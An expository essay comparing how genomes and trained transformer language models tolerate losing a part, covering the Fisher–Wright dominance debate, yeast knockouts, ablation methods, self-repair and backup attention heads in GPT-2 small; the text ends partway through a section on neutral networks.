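# Whether robustness to losing a part is selected for or a by-product, in genomes and in trained neural networks

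## The question and the three explanations biologists give

Robustness to component loss is how well a system keeps working when one of its parts is missing. Biologists study it in organisms that lack a gene, and machine-learning researchers study it in neural networks that lack a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Both organisms and networks are often considerably robust, and the origin of this robustness is an open question.

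Baker's yeast is a standard case. A geneticist deletes one gene (a knockout) and compares the growth of the altered strain with that of the intact one. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) reports that up to half of such deletions hardly change fitness (success at surviving and reproducing) under the growth conditions of the experiment.

The second case is a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. After the words "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". A researcher can ablate one attention layer, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts, and run the model on the same words again. "Paris" often still comes first. In some models, a later layer contributes more after the ablation than it did before, which is called the hydra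 effect.

Neither result shows that evolution or training favoured robustness. The tolerance could have built up as protection against losing parts, or it could be a side effect of something else. If selection directly favoured tolerance of mutations, lineages that mutate often should have more of it. If the tolerance is a side effect of coping with heat or hunger, lineages in more variable environments should have more of it. If it results from how a system performs its function, it should appear even in systems that have never lost a part. For a network, the practical question is whether a different training procedure would have produced a more fragile model.

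Biologists define the effect separately from its origin. In *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability*, Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues (2024) define a buffer gene as one whose activity alters the effects of an exceptionally broad set of mutations or gene variants. They do not assume that selection shaped the gene for this role, since the buffering may be a by-product of the gene's main function.

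### Adaptive, congruent and intrinsic origins

An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up, and its phenotype is any measurable feature that results from the expression of its genes. A mutation is a heritable change in the genotype, and losing a gene altogether is the extreme case. Genetic robustness means that the phenotype stays constant despite such changes. De Visser and colleagues measure it as the inverse of the mutational variance, *V*ₘ, the variation that new mutations cause in a trait. By this measure, a genotype is robust only relative to a reference state with a larger *V*ₘ, ideally its own ancestor. They sort the possible origins of robustness into three classes.

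An adaptive origin means that robustness spread because it reduced the harm done by the perturbation it buffers. In a well-adapted organism, almost every mutation moves a trait away from its best value, so a gene that makes this shift smaller helps its carriers. The gene's advantage equals the total harm it prevents, minus any disadvantage of the buffering itself.

Robustness to mutations has a congruent origin when selection favours protection against another disturbance, usually an environmental one, and the same protection also works against mutations. For example, heat and some mutations both make proteins lose their shape. Chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold, may have spread because they protected cells from heat, and rescued mutant proteins as a by-product.

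In the intrinsic explanation, selection acts on a trait's function, not on its robustness. Robustness is a necessary or likely consequence of how the trait works, and it appears as the trait improves. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* (2020) presents a stronger version, in which robustness is a fundamental property of complex systems and evolution has no influence on it. The weaker version is more useful for comparing organisms with neural networks, because training also improves a function, and robustness could result from that improvement.

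In 2003, de Visser and colleagues thought the congruent explanation was the most likely in many cases, because environmental disturbances are more frequent than mutations, but they called the general importance of each explanation unresolved. The 2020 paper still describes the origin of robustness as strongly debated and probably due to a combination of causes.

### The dispute over dominance

The three classes match positions that the founders of population genetics took around 1930 in an argument about dominance. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, and the copies can be different versions, or alleles. An organism with two identical alleles is a homozygote, and one with two different alleles is a heterozygote. If the heterozygote looks like one of the homozygotes, that homozygote's allele is dominant and the other is recessive. Mutant alleles are usually recessive to the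 wild type, the form common in nature. *Explaining how and explaining why* (Plutynski 2006) reports that 208 of the 221 non-lethal fruit-fly mutations known in the 1920s counted as recessive. A fly with one defective copy of a gene therefore tends to look normal, which is robustness to losing a part at the scale of a single gene.

R. A. Fisher proposed an adaptive explanation in *The Possible Modification of the Response of the Wild Type* (1928). He argued that harmful mutations recur over the life of a species, and that selection favours modifier genes elsewhere in the genome that make the heterozygote more like the wild type. Laboratory stocks offered some support. Mutant flies kept for several generations became less abnormal. When breeders crossed them to unrelated normal flies and then recovered the mutants by inbreeding, much or all of the original abnormality returned. The mutant gene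 had therefore stayed the same while other genes had changed.

The weak point is the strength of the selection. Let *k* be the rate at which the wild-type gene mutates, *v* the viability of the heterozygote relative to the wild type, and *p* the frequency of the mutant gene. New mutations and their removal by selection balance when

*p*(1 − *v*) = *k*.

Heterozygotes make up about 2*p* of the population. A modifier that restored them fully would raise the viability of each by 1 − *v*, so its average advantage is 2*p*(1 − *v*), which equals 2*k*, twice the mutation rate. This advantage does not depend on *v*, because a more harmful mutation gives each carrier more to gain from a modifier but leaves proportionally fewer carriers. With a mutation rate of one in a million, the modifier's advantage is two in a million. Fisher conceded that the process would be "extremely slow" and relied on the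 immense time available.

Sewall Wright doubted that such a small advantage could make a modifier spread, even over a long time. Genes usually have several effects, and he expected a modifier's other effects, or chance, to determine whether it spread long before the small advantage could. Fisher answered that a slight selective effect acting for a long time should equal a large one acting briefly. Plutynski shows that Wright accepted this arithmetic but rejected the assumption that nothing else would affect the modifier in the meantime.

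Wright's own explanation was intrinsic. Mutations mostly inactivate genes, many genes act through enzymes, and the output of a chain of enzymes levels off as the activity of any one of them rises. The University of British Columbia's *The Debate over Dominance* reproduces a passage in which Wright held that increasing a gene's activity soon reaches a point where even doubling its immediate effect adds little to the final result. Halving it again therefore reduces the result just as little, so the heterozygote looks normal even though no modifier has spread.

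De Visser and colleagues use J. B. S. Haldane to represent the congruent position. On their reading, the wild type makes more enzyme than it ordinarily needs as a margin of safety against unusual environments, and under ordinary conditions this margin also covers the loss of one gene copy. Haldane's 1930 note, reprinted in his *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990), makes a different argument. Suppose two copies of an allele supply just enough enzyme to oxidise a substance as fast as it forms. A mutation that disables one copy leaves the organism able to oxidise only about half. If a new version of the allele works twice as fast, an organism with two working copies gains nothing from it, but one with a single fast copy and a disabled one is normal, so the fast version spreads. Haldane called this a modified Fisher effect, and he did not mention the environment in the argument. *Gene expression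 drives the evolution of dominance* (2018) attributes both tolerance of environmental fluctuation and tolerance of lost gene function to Haldane's model.

The discrepancy matters because the surplus of enzyme and the protection it gives are identical in the two versions, yet the origin is congruent if bad environments drove the surplus to spread and adaptive if dead gene copies did. Finding the mechanism of robustness therefore does not settle its origin. Plutynski makes a related point about Wright, arguing that physiological and evolutionary explanations of dominance need not exclude each other. The levelling-off of enzyme output explains how a heterozygote stays normal, but it leaves open why the wild type has enough enzyme to be on the level part.

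Most geneticists eventually sided with Wright, largely because of two results. In 1979 Brian Charlesworth pointed out that more harmful mutations in fruit flies tend to be more recessive, which Wright's account predicts but Fisher's does not. In 1991 H. Allen Orr examined *Chlamydomonas*, an alga that normally lives with one copy of each gene. Its heterozygotes exist in nature only during a brief dormant stage, so selection has had almost no chance to modify them. Yet when researchers forced the alga to grow with two copies, most mutations were already recessive.

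Hussain, in *A dominance-assimilated liability model for complex fitness traits*, disputes how much Orr's result proves. If an alga with two copies of a gene needs no more of its product than an alga with one, then one working copy is enough by simple arithmetic, and the result supports none of the explanations. Two-copy cells are about twice as large, which suggests that they need more of some products, but nobody has shown this gene by gene. Even taken at face value, the result does not rule out one rival to Wright's explanation. Single-copy algae could have evolved surplus enzyme as insurance against bad environments, which would also make their mutations look recessive. Orr's result therefore counts against selection on heterozygotes but cannot distinguish an intrinsic origin from a congruent one.

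### The fitness plateau

De Visser and colleagues also describe whole gene networks geometrically. Each adjustable quantity in the network, such as an enzyme's concentration, is one axis of a space, and each genotype is a point in it. Working genotypes form a high plateau of roughly equal fitness, and failing ones lie beyond its edge. A mutation is a step in some direction, and most steps from the middle of a broad part of the plateau stay on it, while many steps from a narrow strip go over the edge.

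If most of the plateau of working genotypes is narrow, an evolving population will probably reach it at a narrow part, where it is fragile. If selection then moves the population to a wider part because fewer of its mutant offspring fail there, the robustness is adaptive. If the plateau is wide everywhere, any population that reaches it is already robust, and the robustness is intrinsic. Environmental variation shrinks the plateau to the genotypes that work under all the conditions a population meets, since a genotype near the edge may work on an ordinary day and fail on a hot one. The survivors are in the interior, where mutations also do less damage, and their robustness is congruent.

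The picture implies that intrinsic and adaptive robustness arise at different times. As long as the best value of a trait keeps changing, a population evolves toward it regardless of how its robustness changes. Intrinsic robustness appears during this period as part of the improvement in the trait, whereas adaptive robustness accumulates mainly afterward, once selection is holding the trait steady.

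It also explains why a snapshot is weak evidence. A population found today in a wide part of the plateau could have got there by any of the three routes. Telling them apart requires knowing where the population entered, how wide the plateau is elsewhere, and how far the environment moves the edge. An ancestor would show where the population entered, but for most organisms the ancestor is gone. A sample of random working alternatives can show how wide the plateau is elsewhere.

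### Parameters, loss and the parts of a transformer

In a neural network the nearest thing to a genotype is the list of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training begins from largely random parameters and uses a loss, a number that is high when the network's predictions are poor. For a language model the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter and moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it:

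θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ),

where θ is the list of parameters, *L* the loss and η the size of the step. The parameter settings with low loss correspond to the plateau. Ordinary training has no population of competing networks, however, and it computes the loss with every part in place. Whether anything in this process could favour robustness to component loss is therefore a real question, and one cannot answer it by analogy.

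Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the text as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. It has several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own parameters that determine which earlier tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. An MLP layer processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

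Each layer adds its output to its input vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If *x* is the stream at one position before a layer and *f* is the layer's output, the stream afterwards is *x* + *f*. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. In the example above, "Paris" gets the highest probability because it has the highest logit.

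Because a layer's output *f* is added to its input *x*, replacing *f* with zeros leaves *x* intact, and everything the earlier layers added still reaches the top. The later layers do receive an altered stream, and their outputs may change in response, for better or worse.

### Judging a particular case

The same procedure works for a yeast gene and an attention head. Researchers first measure how much the function suffers when the component is removed. They then choose a reference state, which can be an ancestor, a control that evolved or trained under other conditions, or a random alternative that does the same job. Next, they list the perturbations the system was exposed to in its history. A network trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, has been exposed to the loss of parts many times, while one trained without it may never have been. Finally,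 they test each origin by checking whether robustness increases with exposure to the loss itself, increases with exposure to some other disturbance, or is present in comparable systems exposed to neither.

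## Measuring what is lost when a gene or a network part is removed

Geneticists usually judge a knockout by how fast the altered strain grows, and researchers who ablate part of a language model usually look at the logit of the correct next token. In both fields, a small drop can mean that the missing part does very little, that it matters only under conditions nobody tested, or that other parts made up for its absence.

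### Yeast knockouts and duplicate genes

The estimate that up to half of yeast knockouts hardly change fitness comes from a 1998 study by Thatcher and colleagues. De Visser and colleagues attribute these mild effects to other genes that compensate for the missing one. Duplicate genes are the obvious candidates because genomes contain many of them, and a copy that still performs the original function could make up for the loss.

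Duplicates explain only part of the result. De Visser and colleagues, citing Wagner (2000) and Gu and colleagues (2003), report that at least 40% of the yeast genes whose loss has a very small effect have no duplicate. In Gu's data, though, knocking out one gene of a duplicate pair was 20% more likely to have a weak effect than knocking out a single-copy gene. DNA sequences provide a separate check. If duplicates protect each other, changes to their proteins should do less harm, so genes from large families should accumulate more of these changes relative to silent changes in the DNA. Conant and Wagner (2002) found this pattern in some sequenced organisms but not in others.

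When a gene has no duplicate, genes with different functions may compensate for its loss. Hartman and colleagues concluded in 2001, from yeast strains with two mutations each, that this buffering usually comes from a small number of genes in the same biological process as the damaged one. Double mutants reveal redundancy because, if two genes compensate for each other's loss, losing either one does little harm, while losing both does much more harm than the two separate losses added together. De Visser and colleagues call this pattern buffering epistasis, where epistasis means that one gene's effect depends on other genes. The pattern does not seem to be a general property of genomes, since experiments that combined varying numbers of mutations in one strain found no overall tendency for their effects on fitness to compound in this way.

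A gene can also look dispensable because the cell does not need it under the conditions of the experiment. A yeast cell needs its genes for making an amino acid only if the growth medium does not supply that amino acid. Deleting one of them in a rich medium does no harm because the cell was not using its function, not because something else compensated for the loss. De Visser and colleagues warn that deletions with small effects in one laboratory environment may have "formidable" effects in the wild. A survey in a single medium therefore gives only an upper limit on the share of genes that are dispensable under all conditions.

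Compensation can depend on the growth medium. In one experiment, strains of the bacterium *E. coli* accumulated mutations until their fitness had fallen by almost half. Extra chaperone protein restored some of that fitness in a nutrient-rich medium but not in a minimal one. A knockout therefore counts as evidence of robustness only if a researcher shows that the cell needs the gene's function under the test conditions and that the function continues without the gene.

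### Mutational variance and the missing reference state

Even under the right conditions, counting mild knockouts can mislead, because it treats each gene separately. Suppose ten genes control a trait in one species, and losing any one of them reduces the trait by 10%. In a related species, a hundred genes control the trait, and each loss reduces it by 1%. Each gene in the second species looks better buffered, but mutations can hit ten times as many genes, so the expected damage per generation is the same. Hermisson and Wagner, in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, therefore distinguish the buffering of single genes from the robustness of the trait.

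Mutational variance measures the trait as a whole. In simplified form, for a genotype *g* with trait value φ(*g*),

*V*ₘ(*g*) = Σ μ(*g* → *g*′) [φ(*g*′) − φ̄]²,

where μ(*g* → *g*′) is the probability that mutation turns *g* into *g*′, φ̄ is the average trait value among the mutants, and the sum runs over all possible mutants. The smaller *V*ₘ is, the more robust the genotype.

The formula works poorly when almost all mutations change the trait in the same direction, as gene losses do with growth. If every deletion slowed growth by exactly 5%, the variance among the deletion strains would be zero even though every deletion was harmful. Hermisson and Wagner recommend using the average squared or absolute effect in such cases.

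Measuring *V*ₘ directly is laborious. Researchers maintain many separate lines of an organism in very small populations, where selection is too weak to remove most harmful mutations, and later measure how far the lines have drifted apart. In 2003 de Visser and colleagues noted that all these measurements came from wild-type populations. Researchers cannot conclude from a wild-type value alone that robustness evolved, because they have nothing to compare it with.

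The right reference state depends on which origin of robustness is being tested. To test for an adaptive origin, Hermisson and Wagner compare a genotype with its mutational neighbours that have the same trait value and equal or higher fitness. If the genotype has less variance than these neighbours, selection on the trait value alone cannot explain the difference. To separate an adaptive origin from a congruent one, the neighbours must also be as sensitive as the genotype to other disturbances, such as heat. An intrinsically robust genotype is more robust than ancestors with a different trait value, but no more robust than neighbours with the same trait value, so testing for an intrinsic origin requires information about those ancestors.

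Since ancestors are rarely available, many biologists compared the wild type with disturbed or mutant animals. In the classic experiment, from 1953, Conrad Waddington exposed fruit-fly pupae to heat, and about 40% of the adults had a gap in a wing vein, which untreated flies do not normally have. By breeding from selected flies, he eventually obtained the gap without heat, so the flies must have carried hidden genetic differences that affected the vein. Later experiments released hidden variation in other traits, often with a major mutation instead of heat. The usual interpretation was that the wild type buffered these differences and the disturbance broke the buffer.

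Hermisson and Wagner show that greater variation after a disturbance does not imply that the normal organism is more robust to mutation. Suppose ten genes affect the vein in normal flies, and ten others affect it only after a heat shock. Over many generations, selection removes harmful versions of the first ten, while harmful versions of the other ten accumulate without visible effect. A heat shock exposes these accumulated versions, so the flies vary much more. But a new mutation can alter the vein through ten genes in each condition, so *V*ₘ may be the same in both, and the normal fly need not be more robust. Their calculations suggest that this bias is large enough to account for all the observed increases in variation, provided that the effects of genes depend strongly enough on the rest of the genome.

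In 1997, Gibson and van Helden largely avoided the bias by studying fruit fly lines from several wild populations. These lines differed because of chance or different local optima, so selection toward a shared optimum had not made them artificially uniform. Gibson and van Helden introduced a major mutation into every line and examined the halteres, small balancing organs behind the wings. The mutation did not increase the variation among lines, so they found no evidence that the wild type was more robust than the mutant.

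Comparing how much different traits vary does not by itself show which are more robust. Stearns and colleagues inserted pieces of DNA at various places in the fruit-fly genome and found that traits with more influence on fitness varied less, which they took as evidence of robustness. David Houle replied that these traits might simply depend on fewer genes. The same objection applies to comparisons between neural networks of different sizes. Removing one head from a network with a thousand may matter less than removing one from a network with a hundred merely because each head does a smaller share of the computation.

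With neural networks, however, researchers can create the reference state that biologists lack. They can train a second model with the same architecture, data and starting parameters, and change only the suspected cause of robustness.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can divide a transformer's prediction among its components. To produce the logits, the model rescales the final sum and multiplies it by a set of weights for each token. If the rescaling factor stays fixed, the logit of the correct next token is

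logit = Σ **w** · **c**ᵢ + *b*,

where **c**ᵢ is the output of component *i*, **w** is the weight vector for the correct token and *b* is a constant. The term **w** · **c**ᵢ is the component's direct effect, the amount that it adds to the logit by itself.

The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets all later components respond. The direct effect counts only the component's own contribution to the logit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. In most layers the total effect was smaller, because later layers changed their outputs in ways that counteracted the ablation. This compensation outweighed any disruption to later components that use the ablated component's output.

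Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount restored as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Their example is an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5. Ablation reduces this to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5, and the logit would fall by 0.5 if nothing else changed. It actually falls by 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that later computation restored 60% of what the head had contributed. If the logit had fallen by 0.7 instead, the formula would give −0.2. Rushing and Nanda treat such a case as breakage, because later components performed worse without the head.

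The total effect, here a loss of 0.2, corresponds to a knockout's effect on growth. A small total effect can result from self-repair, but it can also mean that the removed head contributed nothing and there was nothing to repair. The source of the 0.3 of repair cannot be determined from the formula. It could be a later head that raises the correct logit more than before, a later head that lowers it less, or the final rescaling, which can amplify whatever remains in the residual stream.

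Rushing and Nanda found that attention heads tend to have large direct effects on only a few tokens, so they measured each head's self-repair on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Averaging over all text would make many heads look dispensable, for the same reason that growing yeast in a rich medium makes genes look dispensable.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A geneticist can delete a gene outright, but a transformer's later layers always receive some vector in place of a removed head's output. Ablating a head therefore means replacing its output with another value, and the measured effect depends on that value.

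The simplest way to remove a network part is to replace its output with a vector of zeros, which is called zero ablation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results. They suggested that later components may rely on an attention head's average output as a constant background, which zero ablation removes along with the information the head carries.

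Mean ablation keeps this background by replacing the head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This removes only what varies among those texts, so the result depends on which texts are used. If every reference text repeats a name, for example, the average still encodes that a name has occurred twice.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different text. The replacement is a value the head really produces, but it carries information from the other text. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts because the effects of single substitutions varied widely.

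All three methods can put a model into a state that it never reaches in normal use. Zeros and the average of many different outputs may both be far from any output the head produces. A resampled output is realistic but may never occur together with the rest of the residual stream. Training shaped the later layers only on combinations that arise in the intact model, so their response to any other combination may be an artefact of the method. In Pythia-160M, a small model, Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating a head in the last layer could raise the correct logit even on tokens where the head had been increasing it.

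Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, worked out how far such substitutes can miss their target. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. Let *a* be such a neuron's activation on a statement, *a*′ its activation on the paired statement, and *m* the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with a value *v* amounts to a dose of

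λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes its information about the verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to the value for the opposite answer.

Ablating a component does not always remove what it contributes. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Replacing it with the midpoint, 2, gives a dose of 0 on both statements. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct verdict. Zero ablation therefore harms one answer and helps the other, without removing the signal from either. Mean ablation gave a dose close to 0 on average in the four models, but the dose could be far from 0 for pairs whose two activations were nearly equal.

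### Name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues studied how it continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

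They traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps later heads from drawing on "John". Three name-mover heads then draw on the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they draw on.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once. They used mean ablation, taking the averages over sentences with three unrelated names so that they would carry no information about a repeated name. The margin fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again in the ablated model, they found other heads supplying the correct name and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

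The backups were already active in the intact model, where four behaved much like name movers, two drew equally on both names, and the other two mainly copied "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout in training had produced the compensation, though McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

A network's tolerance of losing one part is weak evidence that it can tolerate losing several. In early tests, the model still performed the task well when any single MLP layer except the first was removed, but it failed completely when all the MLP layers after the first were removed together.

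Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the circuit again with zero ablation and a single sentence pattern, for which the intact margin was 2.57. Removing the three name movers cost 0.28, or 11%. They also compared joint losses with the sums of separate ones:

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
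| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Removing either group of heads alone does almost no damage, but removing both does almost twice the damage expected from the separate removals. Geneticists look for this same pattern in double mutants. About half of the margin remains even with all eleven heads removed, so other parts of the network also contribute to the correct answer.

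Measured by direct effects, the backup heads account for only about half of the repair. In the intact model, the name movers added 2.52 to the margin and the backups added 0.57, while the other 133 heads together subtracted 0.77. With the name movers removed, the backups added 1.68 and the other heads added 0.39. Rushing and Nanda's formula adds the change in the margin (−0.28) to the lost direct effect (2.52), which gives a self-repair of 2.24, or 89% of the lost direct effect. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11. The other heads' combined contribution rose by 1.16, largely because it was no longer negative.

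Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response affected the output. They ablated the name movers and prevented the backups from responding by holding them at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the response helped preserve the answer. But the backups' direct effects had risen by 1.11, about twice as much, which suggests that the rest of the model also partly compensated for the frozen backups.

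### Does ablation switch the backups on?

The name "backup" suggests a part that starts working when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the compensating components respond to the same signal all the time, and that ablation merely makes their response visible. In their true-or-false task, they varied the dose λ in steps and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict. A component that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then jump. Most of the contributions followed a straight line instead:

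*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ,

where *own* is the component's contribution when the upstream signal is neutral, and γ is the slope. A component with a negative slope contributes more as the upstream signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of the 81 candidate components they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

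Data from Gong and colleagues also suggest a gradual response. They reduced the name movers' outputs by a quarter at a time and, at each step, measured how much margin the model lost when they also ablated a backup head. The average loss rose from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, with no threshold at which the backups became active.

A component can have a negative slope and still make a small positive contribution at full signal, as the backups did as a group, so this evidence does not show that every backup worked against the correct name in the intact model. But a gradual response weakens the case for dedicated spares. If repair comes from components that always respond to the strength of an upstream signal, explaining repair means explaining why training produces such components, and the reason may have nothing to do with losing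 parts.

### Finding a dormant backup

A head that matters only after another head fails is hard to find by studying the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a constructed example. Let *q* be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are missing, and let *a* be the backup's activation, normally 1 and 0 after ablation. The output is

output = *base* + [*q* + (1 − *q*)*a*] · *w*,

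where *w* is the push toward the correct answer. While *q* is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of *a*. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to *a* is zero. A head with no connection to the output can have exactly the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. Once *q* is 0, the bracket equals *a*, so the whole push now depends on the backup, while the unconnected head still does nothing. No score that uses only these measurements of a single head in the intact model can tell the two apart.

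Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head twice. It ablates the head in the intact model, ablates it again in a model that already lacks the primary heads, and ranks heads by how much the effect has grown:

score = (effect with the primary heads removed) − (effect with the primary heads present).

The effect measures how much all the logits change, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. An equal shift in every logit counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method does not require the correct answer, but the researcher has to choose which primary heads to remove.

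Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers. Eight of these heads are documented backups. They scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard method that uses only the intact model, which estimates each head's importance from gradients, scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect in the damaged model alone scored 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing the damaged model with the intact one.

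The result depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC averaged 0.40. The type of ablation mattered less, and the method still scored 0.974 with mean ablation. Single-head ablation was more sensitive to the type, scoring 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation.

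With only eight heads to find, a ranking can have a high AUC even if its top entries are inaccurate. The eight highest-ranked heads included four of the eight documented backups. The labels are also not independent of the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues selected a second set of five weakly active name-moving heads using only measurements of the intact model, and their method found these with an AUC of 0.983.

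The intact model also provides more information about backups than the proof might suggest. The proof concerns a perfectly dormant backup and scores that consider one head at a time. The real backups were already partly active, and ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93. But this simpler ranking was worse than conditional co-ablation at identifying heads with the same function. Removing its top eight heads along with the name movers matched the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing conditional co-ablation's top eight did.

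Evidence from other circuits and models is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran twelve tests covering four kinds of primary heads, comparing their scores with the repair that each head contributed. They measured this repair by holding the head's output at its value in the intact network. The scores agreed with the measured repair better than chance in eleven tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

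Gong and colleagues then tested eight other models from six families, with no documented backups. Each model read a random sequence of tokens twice. Models predict the second copy with induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The researchers removed four induction heads and ten other heads, chosen either by their method or at random. In all eight models, removing the heads chosen by their method did more damage, from 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as removing the random ones.

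Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads, averaged across families. The best method that used only the intact model averaged 6.86, although conditional co-ablation did better than it in five of the eight models and worse in three. The test measures total damage, so a method can score well by choosing heads that were already important before the induction heads were removed. A high score therefore shows that the chosen heads matter for the task, but not that they were dormant backups.

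## Testing whether selection favoured robustness to mutation directly

A gene that buffers mutations benefits only the individuals that carry those mutations, who are usually rare. Wright doubted that such a small advantage could make Fisher's modifiers spread. Whether his doubt applies to all buffers depends mainly on how many mutations a buffer covers and how large the population is.

### The size of the advantage

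Fisher's calculation for a single gene extends to any buffer. If harmful mutations arise at a rate *U* per individual per generation in an organism with one copy of each gene, they lower the population's average fitness by about *U* once selection removes them as fast as they arise. A buffer that made them all harmless would spare its carriers this loss, so its advantage would be about *U*, minus any fitness lost to the buffering itself.

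As in Fisher's case, the average loss of fitness does not depend on how severe the mutations are. If *U* is 0.00001 and each mutation reduces its carrier's fitness by 1%, one individual in a thousand carries one. If each reduces fitness by 10%, only one in ten thousand does, so the average loss is the same. De Visser and colleagues conclude that, as long as mutation and selection are in balance, the frequency of mutations matters far more for the evolution of robustness than the harm each one does.

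In a population of *N* individuals, chance differences in survival and reproduction outweigh any advantage much smaller than 1/*N*. A buffer's advantage is about *U*, the total rate of harmful mutations in the genes it protects, so selection can favour it only if *N* is larger than about 1/*U*. A buffer for one gene with a harmful mutation rate of 0.00001 needs a population of more than about 100,000. A chaperone that fully protected a thousand such genes would have an advantage of 0.01, enough in any population larger than about 100. If producing either buffer lowered fitness by 0.1%, that loss would be a hundred times the single-gene buffer's benefit, but the chaperone would keep a net advantage of 0.9%.

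Direct selection is therefore more plausible for broad buffers, such as chaperones, than for a spare copy of one gene. But chaperones also protect cells from heat, so they may have spread for that reason even if the advantage from buffering mutations was large enough for selection to act on.

Whether selection favours robustness also depends on how an organism reproduces. In a sexual population, recombination keeps combining a buffering gene with existing mutations, and selection favours the gene whenever it reduces their harm. In an asexual population, the gene stays in the lineage where it arose. It gives unmutated carriers no reproductive advantage, and although it helps mutated carriers survive, selection eventually removes them if they are still slightly less fit than unmutated individuals. The gene has a long-term advantage only if the mutants become as fit as the rest or sometimes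 mutate back. De Visser and colleagues conclude that robustness that carries a fitness penalty can evolve in asexual populations only when mutation rates are high and back mutation is substantial. They call the effect of intermediate rates of recombination controversial.

### Neutral networks

Asexual populations can also become more robust without any special buffering gene if some mutations have no effect on fitness. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, modelled a population in which all working genotypes are equally fit and all others are much less fit. Connecting the working genotypes that differ by one mutation produces a neutral network, a more exact version of the fitness plateau. A genotype's robustness is the number of its neighbours that also work.

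Let *P*ₛ be the share of the population with genotype *s*, and ⟨*d*⟩ the average number of working neighbours per individual. In a very large population, the shares settle where

⟨*d*⟩ *P*ₛ = Σ *P*ₜ,

with the sum running over the working neighbours *t* of *s*. In the language of matrices, the shares form the principal eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. The average ⟨*d*⟩ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

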